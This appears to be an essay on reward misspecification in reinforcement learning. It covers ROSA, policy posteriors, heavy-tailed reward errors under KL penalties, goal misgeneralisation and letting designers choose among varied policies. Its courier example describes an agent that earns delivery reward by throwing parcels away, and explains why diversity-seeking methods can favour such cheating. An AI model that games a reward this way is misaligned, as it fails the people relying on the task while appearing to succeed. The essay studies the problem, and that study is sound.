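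Two couriers who could agree on a plan would go to different houses and always succeed. ROSA draws its answers independently, so it needs randomness. GX-Chen and colleagues discuss a method, developed around the same time, in which a language model writes several answers in sequence, so that later answers can take account of earlier ones. They note that it requires longer outputs and a model that can follow a strict format.

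The formula can also exclude unlikely goals. If the three goals are believed to have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best policy for two or three attempts never tries the third option. With four attempts, it tries that option with a probability of about 11 per cent. When all the goals are equally likely, the best policy spreads its probability evenly for any n of 2 or more.

### Testing ROSA

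GX-Chen and colleagues first trained a small network to write numbers under two opposite rewards. One reward favoured numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and the other favoured the opposite parity. The two rewards cancelled out, so every answer had an average reward of zero and the network learned nothing from ordinary training. With ROSA, it learned to give both kinds of answer, satisfying each preference about half the time. The average reward is still zero for a user who receives only one answer, so the benefit comes from being able to ask again.

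In the next test, the language model Gemma 2 2B solved mathematics problems under four rewards, each requiring a correct answer within a different range of lengths. Ordinary training mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced correct answers in all four ranges and solved as many problems overall as ordinary training did. The researchers had to specify the kind of variety they wanted by writing a separate reward for each length range.

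In the third test, eight judges each compared the model's answer with their own target. Only six, three or one of the eight had the correct target, and the model was not told which. ROSA performed better with these noisy rewards than ordinary training did, and better than cautious methods that used the lowest of the eight scores or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. It also achieved a higher pass@k on AIME 2025, a competition outside the training data. But a higher pass@k benefits a user only if there is some way to recognise the right answer.

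These experiments are good evidence that a distribution over rewards can produce useful variety. But all of them give the agent that distribution as an extra input, as GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A designer who has not thought of the school cannot include a reward that protects it.

### Does the policy posterior represent uncertain preferences?

Tolpin represents uncertain preferences with only one reward. If differences in expected return measure how strongly the designer prefers one policy to another, the posterior over policies represents uncertainty about which one the designer prefers.

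This reading is exactly right if the designer's true value for each policy equals its expected return plus an error, drawn separately for each policy from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side. By a standard result in the theory of choice, the probability that a policy has the highest true value is then proportional to exp(expected return), as in the posterior. The errors must have a standard deviation of about 1.28 units of return. A designer who is more certain than that has to multiply the rewards by a larger number.

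The assumption of separate errors is hard to justify, however. If the designer wants vans kept away from the school, all policies that use the south road lose value together. Two of the courier's eight policy tables produce the same trip by route A, yet the assumption allows one to be much more valuable than the other. It also makes many bad policies look promising. In the earlier example, 2 policies return 1 and 98 return 0. Under the assumption, some of the 98 will probably have large positive errors, so there is a 95 per cent chance that one of them is the best. A designer who has only forgotten about the school has no reason to believe that the best policy is probably among those 98.

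Even when the beliefs are right, a single attempt is more likely to succeed if it uses the policy most likely to be correct than if it draws a policy in proportion to the beliefs. With beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2, choosing the likelier policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while drawing in proportion succeeds 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent, of the time.

The more basic problem is that one reward contains no information about what it omits. Routes A and B both earn 1.0, so the posterior gives them equal weight whether the designer is indifferent between them or is 80 per cent likely to object to the road past the school. No calculation based only on the returns could distinguish these cases. The posterior is a reasonable way to express how much the size of a return should matter, but it does not measure how likely the reward is to be incomplete.

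### When the reward is wrong

If the reward is wrong, learning a set of policies can do more harm than learning one. Suppose the courier can scan a parcel at the depot and throw it away, and that this earns the same 1.0 as delivering it. A method that searches for different ways to earn a high return will favor adding a policy that throws the parcel away, because it differs so much from driving to the door. An ordinary agent might have found only one solution, and that might have been delivery.

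The dishonest courier who throws the parcel away avoids the forks, as the third road straight to the door did, so the policy posterior gives this policy twice the weight of route A even when the returns are equal. Cheating often means skipping part of the task, so this bias towards short routes could be common.

If cheating gets a higher return than honest work, the set may contain no honest policies. Suppose cheating saves enough time to get a return of 1.2. A rule that admits policies with at least 90 per cent of the best return then requires 1.08, which excludes every real delivery. The designer could lower the threshold to 80 per cent, but would need to suspect the error to know how far to lower it. A lower threshold would also admit more poor policies.

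Keeping a policy close to a varied reference model doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards that equal the true value plus an error. They show that if extreme errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the original model. Suppose a language model gives a certain answer once in a million times, and the reward mistakenly rates it at 1,000 when other answers get about zero. Raising that answer's share to 1 per cent increases the average reward by about 10, but the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.08. The other 99 per cent of answers are as varied as before, so a measure of variety would barely change.

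Kwa and colleagues find that if the errors are light-tailed, so that extreme errors are much rarer, weakening the penalty can make the optimal policy as useful as desired. The reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed errors, but they warn that future rewards may not be, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in practice.

### Letting people choose

A varied set can also reveal errors in the reward. Suppose a designer watches three policies that all earn 1.0. One delivers the parcel by the north road, one delivers it by the south road, and one throws it away. The designer can see that the reward does not require delivery and can correct it. A single policy that happened to deliver would have hidden the flaw. Even a set in which no policy delivers the parcel is useful as a warning, because the designer will reject all of them.

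People can also supply the information that an underspecified reward lacks, and the set of policies can help find useful questions to ask them. If the policies behave differently on a new CoinRun level, that level is a good one to ask about, and we can detect the disagreement without a reward for that level. One answer could separate the policies that seek the coin from those that run to the end. If each answer rules out half of the remaining policies, five answers are enough to choose one policy from 32.

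A set of policies can make up for an unsettled goal only if it contains the wanted behaviour. Most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents chose the yellow gem over the red line, although a designer who wanted lines would have called that a mistake, so agreement between policies is weak evidence that the goal is right. A deliberate search for variety should do better than random seeds, but only if the policies differ in the behaviour the designer cares about. For example, policies that differ only in their routes would not reveal a problem with what happens to the parcel.

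It is hard to find experiments that show people a varied set of policies and test whether they notice a flawed reward. The closest work covers parts of this process. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) proposes learning several hypotheses about the reward. Under its definition of goal misgeneralisation, an agent behaves as if it were maximising some other reward, both in training and afterwards, but this matches the true reward only in training. A list of hypotheses that includes both rewards gives a person a specific choice to make.

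*Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* builds a set of policies for many possible rewards, each a weighted combination of known features. The algorithm adds one policy at a time to improve the set's result under the worst of these rewards, assuming that the agent can use the best policy in the set for whichever reward applies. The resulting sets were varied in a grid world and with simulated robots, even though variety was not the aim. Suppose a designer cares only about speed or only about quiet, but hasn't yet said which. A set with one fast, noisy route and one slow, quiet route suits either preference, provided the designer eventually reveals it. The method can't prepare for a concern missing from the list of features.

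People have also used sets of suggested actions successfully. Hints usually helped players in Milani Fard and Pineau's Wikipedia game, but the players were given a target word, so the goal was already settled. The game therefore tested whether people could use suggestions, not whether they could correct a reward.

The designer may also choose badly. Suppose each policy independently has a 5 per cent chance of looking excellent while doing something the designer would reject if they saw it. A set of 20 then has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one such policy, and the designer may well pick it because it looks good. Showing the designer what happened to each parcel, as well as the route and delivery time, would reduce this risk more than adding policies.
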